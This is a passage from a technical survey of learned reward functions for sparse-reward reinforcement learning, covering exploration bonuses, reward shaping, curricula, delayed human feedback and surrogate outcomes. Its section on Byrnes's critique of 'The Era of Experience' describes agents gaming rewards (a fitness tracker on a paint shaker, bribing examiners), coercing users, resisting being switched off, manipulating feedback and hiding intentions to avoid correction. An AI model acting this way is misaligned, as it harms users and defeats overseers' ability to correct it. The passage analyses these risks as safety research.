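When the phrase is harmless, $\Delta$ is 0 and the reward for the phrase stays at 0.24. The meta-gradient corrects a wrong reward only if that reward hurts the policy. If the phrase takes up space that the model needs for its solution and lowers the success rate from 50% to 45%, then $\Delta=-0.05$ and the meta-gradient reduces the reward. This would happen even if the predictor were perfectly accurate on past episodes.

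That five-point difference has to show up in the primary reward. Measuring it with a standard error of 2.5 points takes about 800 checked answers with the phrase and 800 without. PRIME's training data comprised 150,000 problems with four answers each, so 1,600 extra checks would be a small addition, and a single batch could help correct many rewards at once. For language models, the computation is a bigger obstacle. Fanconi and colleagues considered that the full bilevel problem required too much computation, so they alternated between updating the reward and the policy, without differentiating through the policy's updates.

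To save memory and computation, the meta-gradient could tune only a few weights on the predictor's rewards, perhaps one for each type of step, and leave the predictor itself unchanged. This would not reduce the amount of primary reward needed. If the phrase lowered a success rate of 1 in 1,024 by the same tenth, detecting the harm equally well would take about 1.6 million checked answers.

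## How can a system get its first successes?

Meta-gradients, reward search and return decomposition can all make good use of a success, but none guarantees that the agent will have one. If random behaviour almost never succeeds, something outside the outer loop has to improve the odds. A novelty bonus can lead the agent into unfamiliar parts of its environment, and a designer can supply hints about what progress looks like. The agent can also start with an easier version of the task, or with a policy that already gets many of the steps right. Each method relies on an assumption about the task, and an error in that assumption can carry over into the learned reward.

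### A bonus for novelty

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching states the agent has seldom visited. It doesn't depend on the primary reward, so it works from the first episode. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, combine such a bonus with a learned reward like LIRPG's. Their method, EXPLORS, trains the agent on

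$$\hat r(s,a)=r^{ex}(s,a)+r^{in}_\eta(s,a)+B(s),\qquad B(s)=\frac{c}{\sqrt{(c/B_{\max})^2+n(s)}} .$$

Here $n(s)$ counts the agent's visits to $s$ and to any states the designer has grouped with it. $B_{\max}$ is the bonus for a new state, and $c$ sets how slowly the bonus fades. If both are 1, the bonus is 1 at first, 0.1 after 99 visits and 0.01 after 9,999.

The learned reward follows a simplified meta-gradient:

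$$\Delta\eta\ \propto\ \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(G^{ex}_t-V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\eta\Big[r^{in}_\eta(s_t,a_t)-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s_t)\,r^{in}_\eta(s_t,b)\Big].$$

When an action leads to a higher primary return than the value function predicted, the update raises that action's learned reward relative to the other actions in the same state. Unlike LIRPG's update, it works with any kind of learner.

In the two-button example, with the same step sizes as before and a value function that predicts 0, pressing A raises $\eta_A$ by 0.1 and lowers $\eta_B$ by 0.1, whereas LIRPG would have left $\eta_B$ unchanged. The system therefore learns more from a success with the new update, but pressing B still changes nothing because its return is 0. The system needs something other than this update to reach its first success, and in EXPLORS that is the bonus.

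Devidze and colleagues proved how much this matters on a chain of states. The agent starts in the middle, the only reward lies $n_1$ steps to the right, and $n_2$ empty states lie to the left. For $n_1=20$ and $n_2=40$, their formulas give these learning times:

| Added to the primary reward | Time steps to learn the best policy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | At least 524,288 on average |
| Learned reward | At least 524,288 on average |
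| Bonus | 1,240 |
| Learned reward and bonus | At most 62 |

The lower bound is the same with and without the learned reward, because nothing trains that reward until the agent reaches the end of the chain. Once the bonus has led the agent there, the learned reward makes learning 20 times faster, presumably because it can mark the whole route at once, while the basic algorithm passes information about success back one state per trip. The proof uses simplified versions of the learner and both rewards, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

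Experiments in three small environments showed the same pattern. One was a chain of this size, one a grid of four rooms, and one a line on which the agent had to pick the right one of ten keys before going to the goal. EXPLORS did better than the bonus alone, the learned reward alone, and versions of two earlier reward learners, LIRPG and SORS. (SORS fits a reward that ranks episodes in the same order as their primary returns.)

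Some runs included decoys, places that gave a reward of 0.01 when the goal gave 1. Systems with a learned reward but no bonus could settle for a decoy, and in the key environment they did worse than an agent with no learned reward. This happens because the meta-gradient strengthens whatever primary reward the agent finds first. The bonus keeps the agent looking long enough to find the goal.

In these experiments, Devidze and colleagues ran a variant of their own formula in which the learned reward also affects earlier actions. They didn't run the original LIRPG, so the results are good evidence that a learned reward needs help with exploration, but weaker evidence of how badly LIRPG would have done.

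### Where novelty misleads

A novelty bonus works well on a chain because the chain has few states and all the new ones on the right lie on the way to the goal. In the ten-choice task, the bonus helps more in some versions than in others. If an episode ends at the first wrong choice, an agent that always returns to the furthest point it has reached and never repeats a mistake succeeds within 11 episodes. If the agent instead makes all ten choices before it learns anything, and every sequence leads to a different final state, all 1,024 final states are equally new. The bonus then only prevents repetition, which cuts the average wait from 1,024 episodes to about 513.

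A bonus also works only if the system can tell which states are really new. An agent that finds a television showing random noise may watch it forever, because every picture is new. Putting all the pictures in one group solves this, but someone has to choose the groups, and a bad choice could put a promising corridor in the same group as a dead end.

Exploration can also lead the learned reward to favor unnecessary actions. The first success usually follows a roundabout route, and the update raises the learned reward for the actions along it, including the detours. Later successes by shorter routes can correct this, but only if the agent has enough of them.

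### Can a learned reward do its own exploring?

Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, leave out the separate bonus. In their method, ReLara, a second agent chooses an extra reward for the acting agent at every step. This second agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning on the primary reward, much as in the method of Pappalardo and colleagues. Its rewards are random at first, and Ma and colleagues argue that this widens exploration by pushing the policy in many directions.

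ReLara had the highest average return on eight of ten simulated control tasks that gave a reward of 1 only when the agent met its target. When a robot arm had to push a cube to a given point, ReLara averaged 58.7 and no other method got above 0.6. When a four-legged robot had to crawl past a distance mark, ReLara averaged 67.8, compared with 9.6 for SAC, a standard algorithm that also trains ReLara's acting agent, and 5.4 for EXPLORS. SAC, which uses no learned reward, beat EXPLORS on eight of the ten tasks, so the advantage EXPLORS had in small worlds didn't carry over to these tasks.

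It is less clear that random rewards explain ReLara's success. Removing the second agent from the first half of training slowed learning, but this also removed many useful rewards it had learned by then. The rewards were already higher near the goal after 100,000 of 300,000 steps in the one task where Ma and colleagues plotted them over time. Until the first success, the second agent has only zeros to learn from, like a meta-gradient, but its early rewards are at least new random numbers each time, unlike those of an untrained reward network.

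Cho and Tran explore more systematically. IRPO gives each copy of its policy five updates on its own exploration reward, then weights copy $k$ by

$$\omega_k=\frac{e^{J_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{J_j/\tau}},$$

where $J_k$ is the primary return of the copy and $\tau$ controls how strongly the best copy dominates. With four copies, returns of 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, and $\tau=0.1$, the successful copy gets 98% of the weight. One success among the copies is therefore enough to move the starting policy, even if that policy never succeeds itself. If every copy returns zero, the gradient is zero.

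IRPO had the best final results in seven of nine sparse-reward environments, and one or two other methods matched it in the other two. The comparison counted the experience needed to construct the exploration rewards. DRND, which adds a novelty bonus to PPO's reward, hardly improved on PPO in four of the mazes and learned nothing on a robot-arm task. Cho and Tran attribute this to mixing the two rewards, which makes it hard for the agent to tell what the task itself rewards.

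Cho and Tran tried switching IRPO to the ordinary policy gradient once the starting policy began to earn primary reward. Both abrupt and gradual switches made the final results worse. IRPO looks for a policy from which five exploratory updates lead to success, and such a policy may not succeed by itself. IRPO doesn't learn its rewards, but a system that does could run into the same problem if it explores in one way and then trains its learned reward in another. IRPO's exploration rewards are also based on the assumption that spreading out is useful, which is reasonable in a maze. Cho and Tran leave tasks such as handling objects to future work.

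### Hints that leave the best policy alone

A designer often knows what progress looks like even when success is rare, and can add this knowledge to the primary reward as a hint. The agent may then pursue the hint instead of the task. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) shows this risk in a grid world where the agent gets 100 for reaching the far corner, and a hint adds 50 whenever it enters the centre cell. The agent can collect 50 every other move by stepping in and out of the centre.

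Potential-based shaping removes this incentive. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the extra payment

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

In the grid world, let the centre have a potential of 50 and every other cell 0, with $\gamma=0.99$. Entering the centre pays 49.5 and leaving it costs 50. The cost comes one step later, so after discounting it is also worth 49.5, and the round trip earns nothing. Over a whole episode the payments cancel in the same way:

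$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

The ideal potential is the highest return the agent can still get from each state. With that potential, the best action scores 0 right away and every other action scores less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. But a designer who can write down this potential has more or less solved the task. Two of the methods in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* assume an expert who already has the best policy and designs rewards for a learner. For designers without that policy, as *Reward Training Wheels* (2025)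 notes, finding a potential that leads to good behaviour quickly is still difficult.

The cancellation that makes potential-based shaping safe also limits how much it can help. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that it gives a value-learning agent exactly the same updates as starting with different value estimates. Such an agent benefits from a good potential because it acts on its estimates from the beginning. For a policy-gradient agent that uses full returns, the sum from step $t$ onwards becomes

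$$G_t-\Phi(s_t).$$

The extra term is the same for every action the agent could take at step $t$, so it acts only as a baseline. Gupta and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and can even add noise. Suppose the potential in the ten-choice task is the number of right choices so far. The agent receives 1 for each right choice but loses the whole amount at the end, so shaping doesn't help a policy gradient with full returns find its first success.

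A bad potential can still slow learning, because the guarantee doesn't cover how long learning takes. If the potential rises along a dead-end corridor, a value-learning agent starts with estimates that are too high there and has to unlearn them. The original guarantee also assumes a fixed potential. If the system is going to learn the shaping reward, the speed at which that reward adapts may matter for the learner's stability, but Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the two as unresolved.

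### Learning how far to trust a hint

A system can instead learn how much weight to give a hint. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), Hu and colleagues train the policy on

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r^{ex}(s,a)+z_\phi(s,a)\,f(s,a),$$

where $f$ is the designer's hint and $z_\phi$ is an adjustable weight for each state and action. The outer loop changes the parameters $\phi$ so that a policy trained on $\tilde r$ earns more primary reward. For a single policy-gradient step, the LIRPG derivation gives the outer update

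$$\Delta\phi\ \propto\ \nabla_{\theta'}J^{ex}\;\Big[\alpha\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}f(s_i,a_i)\,\nabla_\phi z_\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Helpful hints should get larger weights, and harmful ones should get smaller or negative weights. Learning these weights is easier than learning a reward from scratch, especially if one weight covers many states. But the first factor of the meta-gradient is still the gradient of the primary return, so the weights stay at their initial values while every return is zero.

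Gupta and colleagues use a more flexible mixture in their method, BARFI. The learned reward is

$$r_\eta(s,a)=\eta_1(s,a)+\eta_2(s)\,r^{ex}(s,a)+\eta_3(s)\,f(s,a),$$

so the system can adjust the hint, adjust the primary reward, or add something of its own. It updates the mixture with the implicit gradient described earlier, and approximates the inverse matrix in that formula with the first few terms of a series.

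BARFI also learns the agent's discount factor and subtracts a penalty proportional to it from the outer objective. The penalty favours rewards that let the agent succeed while looking only a short way ahead. This partly fixes a weakness of implicit gradients, which otherwise don't account for how easy a reward is to learn from.

Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with adding the hint directly and with potential-based shaping. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and can score up to 500. In MountainCar, it rocks a weak car back and forth until the car can climb out of a valley, and the best score is close to 1.

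| | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Hint added directly | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The good hints rewarded actions that a known, successful policy would take. The bad one rewarded the actions of a poor policy, and the partly useful one rewarded speed. In CartPole, BARFI did slightly worse than adding the hint directly to the reward when the hint was good, but far better when it was bad. In the grid world, BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre.

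Potential-based shaping gave strange results on CartPole because the hints depended on the action, which the original method doesn't allow. Gupta and colleagues extended the formula to $\gamma f(s',a')-f(s,a)$, and over the rest of the episode these shaping rewards add up to $-f(s_t,a_t)$. Each action therefore loses exactly as much credit as the hint assigned to it, which reverses the hint's effect. The results are weak evidence about potential-based shaping as Ng and colleagues defined it.

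### When success is too rare to expose a bad hint

None of these experiments combined a seriously misleading hint with a primary reward that the agent rarely found. CartPole normally gives a reward for every step the pole stays up, so even poor agents get informative scores. MountainCar gives a reward only for success, but agents that just added the speed hint to this reward already averaged 0.63. BARFI also begins with a warm-up in which the agent trains on the plain sum of reward and hint, which probably produced successes on these tasks for the outer loop to learn from.

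The ten-choice task shows what could happen otherwise. Suppose a hint recommends the right option for eight choices and the wrong one for two.

| Chance of following each recommendation | Success rate | Batches of 100 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 9% |
| 80% | 1 in 149 | 49% |
| 90% | 1 in 232 | 35% |
| 99% | 1 in 10,800 | 0.9% |

The hint is partly wrong but useful at first. As the policy goes from following the hint 50% of the time at each choice to 80%, successes become about seven times as common. The outer loop needs to use these successes to correct the two bad recommendations. Otherwise, the policy keeps moving towards the hint, and the evidence against the hint disappears. An implicit gradient is especially prone to this problem because it evaluates the policy after training on the mixture, when the agent follows the hint most closely. Keeping the policy somewhat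 random would preserve the evidence, but the agent would make more mistakes on the eight choices where the hint is right.

If the primary return stays at zero, the penalty on the discount factor is the only part of BARFI's outer objective that still has a gradient. The outer loop would then keep lowering the discount factor, so the agent would give immediate hints more and more weight relative to a distant goal.

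Language models have made hints easy to produce. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues report success rates competitive with human-designed rewards on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks, though below Eureka's on some of these tasks. Checking whether a hint is useful still requires primary reward.

### Practising on easier goals

An agent can also get its first successes on an easier task. In the ten-choice task, the agent can start with nine right choices already made, so that it succeeds half the time by guessing. Once it gets the last choice right 90% of the time, it starts with eight right choices made, and so on back to the beginning. Its success rate at the start of each stage is 50%, then 45%, then about 41%, and it never falls below 19%, so every stage produces plenty of successes for estimating the meta-gradient. This method requires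 at least one known solution and a simulator that can start the agent from intermediate states along it.

DISCOVER, the method that Diaz-Bone and colleagues use to pick practice goals, doesn't need a known solution. From the states the agent has already reached, it selects the goal $g$ that maximises

$$\alpha\big[V(s_0,g)+\beta\sigma(s_0,g)\big]+(1-\alpha)\big[V(g,g^*)+\beta\sigma(g,g^*)\big].$$

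$V(x,y)$ estimates how quickly the agent can get from $x$ to $y$, with higher values meaning faster, and $\sigma$ measures how much the estimates from several value networks differ. The starting state is $s_0$ and the real goal is $g^*$. The first bracket favours goals that the agent can probably reach but can't yet reach reliably. The second favours goals that are, or might be, close to the real one.

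At first the agent has never been near $g^*$, so it has to estimate $V(g,g^*)$ by generalising from trajectories between other states. It learns from episodes that earned no primary reward, as well as those that did, by treating a state it happened to reach as if that had been the goal.

In randomly generated mazes, methods that looked for new goals in every direction eventually succeeded in two dimensions but consistently failed in more than three, while DISCOVER succeeded in up to six. In the standard tests, which included a four-legged robot in a maze and a robot arm moving a cube, exploration methods without practice goals, including one based on curiosity, failed even on the easier versions. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also tried replacing the agent's estimate of direction with the straight-line distance to the goal, or with values learned by a simpler agent in the same maze. Either substitute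 made exploration only slightly faster, so the agent's own estimates were already fairly good.

All this assumes that the system can describe the goal as a state and can check whether the agent has reached any other state. That is easy with positions in a maze. In the ten-choice task, the approach fails if the agent can't see whether its first five choices were right, because it then can't tell when it has reached the goal of "five right so far".

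DISCOVER doesn't learn a reward, but a meta-gradient could use the successes on its practice goals to learn one. The learned reward could then fit the practice too closely. Suppose an agent practises opening a door with the key already in its hand. The meta-gradient would produce a reward for walking straight to the door, and nothing during practice would correct this. When the agent later starts without the key, the same reward would lead it to a locked door. Practice on the full task would reveal the mistake only if the agent still sometimes opened the door.

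### Starting with a policy that sometimes succeeds

The last option is to improve the policy before reward learning begins, by training it to imitate demonstrations or by starting with a pretrained model. Improvements at each step multiply, so in the ten-choice task, increasing the chance of each right choice from 50% to 90% raises the success rate from $0.5^{10}\approx0.1\%$ to $0.9^{10}\approx35\%$.

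| Chance of each right choice | Success rate | Batches of 100 with a success | Relative error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 9% | 320% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 94% | 59% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% | 14% |

With twenty choices the difference is even larger. The success rate rises from about one in a million to 12%. Rewards for a right final answer work at all with language models mainly because initial training has already made most of the necessary steps fairly likely. In the film-quotation experiment, a starting success rate of a few per cent was enough.

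But a pretrained policy needs a reasonable chance of getting every necessary step right, not just high average accuracy. If the demonstrations never included the right option for one of the ten choices, a policy might get each of the other nine right 90% of the time but pick that option only once in 1,000 tries. It would make the right choice 81% of the time on average, yet succeed only once in about 2,600 episodes, less often than an agent that guesses. More training on the same demonstrations would make this policy worse, because it would make the missing option even less likely.

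*Reinforcement Learning With Sparse Rewards Using Guidance From Offline Demonstration* (Rengarajan, Vaidya and Sarvesh, 2022) uses recorded demonstrations to guide agents whose reward indicates only partial or full completion of the task. Ma and colleagues object that demonstration-based methods often need expensive human work and transfer poorly to unfamiliar tasks.

A good starting policy can mean that the reward is learned from only a narrow part of the task. If every demonstration takes the long way round a lake instead of the bridge across it, the agent succeeds often and the meta-gradient has plenty of data, but all of it comes from the long route. The learned reward may then favour that route so strongly that the agent never tries the bridge. Away from the familiar route, the reward network's outputs remain close to arbitrary, so they could easily encourage a new agent that starts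 from scratch to keep wandering without reaching the goal.

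## What changes when outcomes are expensive, take months or come from people?

In most of the experiments so far, a simulator supplied the primary reward, so researchers could measure it millions of times. David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose using learned rewards where that isn't possible. They expect future agents to work with people for months or years, for example as health assistants or language tutors. A neural network would compute the reward from an agent's interactions with its user and environment. For the goal "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and for learning Spanish it might be the user's exam results.

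The user would also give feedback, such as how satisfied they are, which would adjust the reward network. Silver and Sutton call this a bilevel process, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measurements at the lower level. In a footnote, they say human feedback could be the agent's overall objective, which it maximises by building an intrinsic reward function. The feedback is then the primary reward, and the network's output is the learned reward. They argue that a small amount of human data could support a large amount of autonomous learning. The essay sketches this idea in a few paragraphs and reports no experiments.

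### How much feedback does one comparison take?

The lower level would have plenty of data, since a watch can record heart rate all day, but the top level would have much less. Users soon tire of giving ratings, and each rating mostly reflects that day's workout, while fitness takes months to change. A hard training plan may even get poor ratings in the weeks when it is working best. If the system waits for fitness results instead, it gets a few per user per year.

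Suppose users are satisfied on 50% of days under one reward function and 55% under another. The usual standard for an experiment is a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is. The number of ratings needed for each reward function is then

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two satisfaction rates. With 0.50 and 0.55, this gives about 1,560.

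| Satisfaction rates | Ratings per reward function | Time for one user to rate both, once a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 384 | 2 years |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 9 years |
| 50% and 52.5% | 6,260 | 34 years |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 | 215 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat each rating as independent, and one person's ratings on neighbouring days tend to be alike.

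If the system pools many users, 3,120 of them can provide the second row's ratings in a day. But the result then describes the average user, and much of the proposal's appeal is that the reward would suit the individual. A search that measured 80 candidate reward functions this precisely would need about 125,000 outcomes in total.

Measuring outcomes in more detail helps a little. If a change raises an exam's pass rate from 50% to 55% by raising everyone's marks slightly, and the marks follow a bell curve, comparing marks requires about 990 pupils per reward function, instead of the 1,560 needed to compare pass rates.

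A meta-gradient doesn't need this much certainty at every step. With only 100 outcomes for each of the two reward functions, the better one scores higher about three times in four, and over many small updates the mistakes partly cancel. An outer loop can therefore work with imprecise outcomes if it makes many updates. When outcomes arrive late, it can't make as many, because each update has to wait for results. Silver and Sutton note that drug trials on real patients take time however good the AI is, and suggest that such delays could act as "a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. These delays would also slow reward learning.

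### An objection that more feedback wouldn't answer

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the proposal would produce dangerous agents once they became good enough at planning. His argument would hold even if feedback were plentiful and immediate.

Byrnes interprets the proposal as a small learning system inside the reward function. The user presses a "good" or "bad" button, and the small system uses these presses to set the weights on perhaps 100 measurements. He mainly argues that every possible setting of these weights gives a powerful agent a reason to do something terrible. An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, or force its user to exercise and prevent them from switching it off. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If he is right,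 more feedback only helps the system choose among dangerous reward functions.

Byrnes also considers the case where human feedback is the agent's overall objective. The agent could then get more reward by pressuring or manipulating people into giving positive feedback. Asking for feedback more often doesn't remove that incentive.

Silver and Sutton's essay does address safety, arguing that user feedback would let people correct a bad reward step by step. In their example, an agent starts turning everything into paperclips, people show concern, and the reward changes before the agent uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people adjust the goals they set for each other, and concede that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver made the same argument but said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount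 of research remained.

Byrnes accepts that correcting agents by trial and error works today. He expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding its intentions.

Byrnes's claim about every possible reward function rests on examples rather than a proof. A network that takes the user's conversations as input could also express much more than 100 weights can. Byrnes replies that a more sophisticated reward would change how an agent exploits it but wouldn't prevent exploitation. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but that nobody has found one.

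This dispute is mainly about agents that don't exist yet, but late feedback weakens Silver and Sutton's answer even for simple agents, because a correction can arrive too late to prevent the harm. If a fitness plan slowly wears out people's knees, the system could keep recommending it for years before any feedback reflected the damage.

### Practising between matches

When the primary reward is only available occasionally, the agent can train on something else in between. *How Should an Agent Practice?* (Rajendran et al., 2020) compares this to sport. The agent gets primary reward only in matches. Between matches it practises, possibly in a different environment, with only a learned reward to train on. Similarly, a tutoring program could practise on simulated pupils and treat real exams as matches.

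The method adapts LIRPG. After a match, the agent updates its policy on the primary reward, which gives parameters $\theta'$. It then practises and takes another step on the learned reward alone, which gives $\theta''$. The meta-gradient has the same two factors as before, but they now come from different episodes:

$$\nabla_\eta J^{ex}=\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta''}J^{ex}}_{\text{from a match}}\ \underbrace{\nabla_\eta\theta''}_{\text{from practice}} .$$

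So the system can estimate how the learned reward affects the policy during practice, however rare matches are. It needs a match only to judge whether that effect was good. For this, it can wait for the next match or use a stored copy of the last match, with the usual correction for old episodes.

Rajendran and colleagues first tried this in a corridor of eight cells, with trash at the left end and a bin at the right. The agent earned 1 for each delivery to the bin and had three practice episodes before every match. It soon learned to make one delivery per match, and after about 100 matches it began to make two. To see how a good practice reward changed during training, they held the policy fixed at different stages and let the learned reward settle. At the start, the reward was highest towards the bin, so the agent practised carrying trash there. After 200 matches, when it could already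 do that, the reward was highest for being back at the left end without trash. A good practice reward therefore depends on what the agent can already do, so a fixed one would become less suitable as the agent learns.

The larger tests used two video games. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent practised against a wall for 3,000 steps after every match. In PacMan, it practised in the usual maze without the ghosts that chase the player. The policy changed many times within each practice session, and the system used the stored match to evaluate every change. The system could therefore update the learned reward many times from a single match, although a stored match becomes less relevant the more the policy has changed since it was played.

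In both games, agents that practised reached good scores in fewer matches than agents that only played matches. Practising on a fixed, random reward network gave very poor results, so the benefit came from learning the reward and not just from the extra training. A version that practised on a network trained to predict the match reward did worse than the meta-gradient version in Pong. In PacMan it learned much faster at first, probably because a reward for eating pellets is already good to practise with, but it ended slightly lower.

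Rajendran and colleagues also compared practice with an equal amount of extra match play. Practice was still better in Pong, perhaps because the agent practised against a wall, which is an easier opponent to learn from. It was not better in PacMan, because the practice maze had no ghosts and the agent could not learn to avoid them there.

These results are good evidence that a meta-gradient can reduce the number of matches an agent needs. But only a short practice session separated the matches, and the score changed with every point in Pong and every pellet in PacMan, so rewards came quickly and often. Rajendran and colleagues list delayed, sparse and difficult-to-obtain rewards as remaining challenges. Even the corridor agent, with only two possible moves, needed about 100 matches before it made a second delivery, which would take more than eight years at one match a month.

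### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Practice doesn't help if each result takes years to arrive. Researchers in medicine and economics have long dealt with this problem by using surrogate outcomes. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. Let $S$ be the early measurements, $X$ what was known about a person beforehand, and $Y$ the late outcome. The surrogate index is

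$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y\mid S=s,\ X=x\,\big],$$

the average late outcome of past people with the same early measurements and background. In a new experiment, the researchers compute the index for everyone as soon as the early measurements are in. They then compare its average between people who received the treatment and people who didn't.

For this to give the right answer, the treatment must be assigned fairly, ideally at random, and two further conditions must hold. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states them formally. The surrogacy condition is

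$$A\perp Y\mid S,X ,$$

where $A$ is the treatment and $\perp$ means "is independent of". Once the early measurements are known, knowing whether someone received the treatment must not improve the forecast of their late outcome. The comparability condition requires the early measurements to predict the late outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the past data.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. The estimate was available seven and a half years earlier, and its standard error was 35% smaller because the index leaves out much of the random variation in people's later careers. Achieving the same reduction by enlarging the experiment would take more than twice as many people. In the earlier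 example, a reduction of that size would cut the 1,560 outcomes to about 660.

The choice of statistical method matters when there are many early measurements. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalysed the same experiment. As the researchers added more quarters and included earnings and welfare payments, the estimate moved closer to the truth with ridge regression, which keeps the weight on each measurement small, but not with ordinary regression.

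Companies often estimate the long-run effect on a metric more crudely, by using the short-run effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which looks at industry practice, describes this as the simplest approach.

A reward learner would use the index to choose a policy, which is a harder test than estimating one average effect. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tried this with a company's revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue the company eventually earned. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach. So a forecast of the long-term outcome can be a much better target than the same quantity measured early.

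### How a surrogate fails

Suppose the tutoring program drills pupils on the format of a practice test and raises their scores by 10 points. If pupils who scored 10 points higher in past classes were 5 percentage points more likely to pass the exam, the index predicts that the program will raise the pass rate by 5 percentage points, but the true effect could be zero. Surrogacy fails because two pupils with the same practice score now have different chances of passing, depending on whether they earned it by drilling or by understanding the subject.

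An early measurement can mislead even when the treatment affects the final outcome only through what is measured. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change to a subscription service could increase use but reduce retention, an example of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose 80% of subscribers are loyal and would hardly ever cancel, while 20% are close to leaving. A redesign leads the loyal subscribers to use the service five more hours a month. The others use it one hour less, and their cancellation rate rises from 30% to 35%. Average use rises by 3.8 hours, but the overall cancellation rate rises by one percentage point. An index that included each subscriber's loyalty would account for this, but the company may have no measure of loyalty.

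Relying on a surrogate index is riskier for a learned reward than for an ordinary experiment. An experimenter tests a treatment designed for other reasons, which the index may or may not fit. An outer loop repeatedly changes the reward to raise the index, so it tends to find shortcuts such as drilling. The more it raises the index, the less the new pupils resemble the past pupils whose results trained it, so comparability fails too.

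Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, write that the strong conditions on surrogates "almost always fail in practice". They keep measuring the real outcome for some people and use the early measurements only to reduce the noise. In a simple version of this idea, a school has practice scores for 10,000 pupils and exam results for a random 1,000 of them. It averages the predicted exam results over all 10,000, then adds the average prediction error among the 1,000:

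$$\text{estimate}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{\text{all}}\mu_i+\frac{1}{1{,}000}\sum_{\text{examined}}(Y_i-\mu_i).$$

If drilling has inflated the predictions, the second sum corrects for it. If the predictions explain half the variation in exam results, the 1,000 results are about as informative as 1,800 would be without predictions. This helps when exams are expensive to mark, but not when results arrive late, because the correction can't be calculated without them.

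An outer loop could still use the index for frequent updates and refit it whenever a batch of real outcomes arrived. Between refits, though, the loop could exploit the index's errors, as with step scorers.

Whether a surrogate is good enough depends on the alternative. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) checked the surrogate index against 200 experiments at Netflix. It notes that short-term and long-term effects often differ because novelty wears off, people tire of a feature, or clickbait attracts them only once. It still concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, running more and shorter experiments makes up for each one being less reliable. That conclusion holds when each experiment tests a separate idea, but it is less reassuring for an outer loop, where each update builds on the last and the errors could all push in the same direction.

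### Podcasts that take two months to judge

Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that listeners would keep coming back to, and measured this over the 60 days after someone first heard a show. For a new show, it had to wait two months for the first complete result. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald et al., 2025) describes a system that updates its estimate of the 60-day result every day, based on whether listeners return.

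The system first learns how a show's early days relate to its later ones from complete 60-day records of older shows. For a new show, it combines that knowledge with the days observed so far to estimate the show's long-term appeal and how uncertain that estimate is. It then uses Thompson sampling, which picks each show about as often as the show is likely to be the best. Shows with uncertain estimates still get some listeners, so a show with a slow first week isn't dropped permanently.

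Zhang and colleagues used real listening data to simulate choosing which of 200 shows to recommend. They measured how much 60-day listening each method lost compared with always recommending the best show. An algorithm that used only whether people returned on the second day kept losing listening at a steady rate. An algorithm that waited for complete results did about as badly for 60 days and then improved. The new method came close to a hypothetical algorithm that received each 60-day result immediately.

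In another simulation, a new show replaced one of the 60 available at each step. Waiting for complete results was now no better than looking at second-day results, because the shows changed too quickly for complete results to be useful. The new method lost less than half as much listening as either of those approaches.

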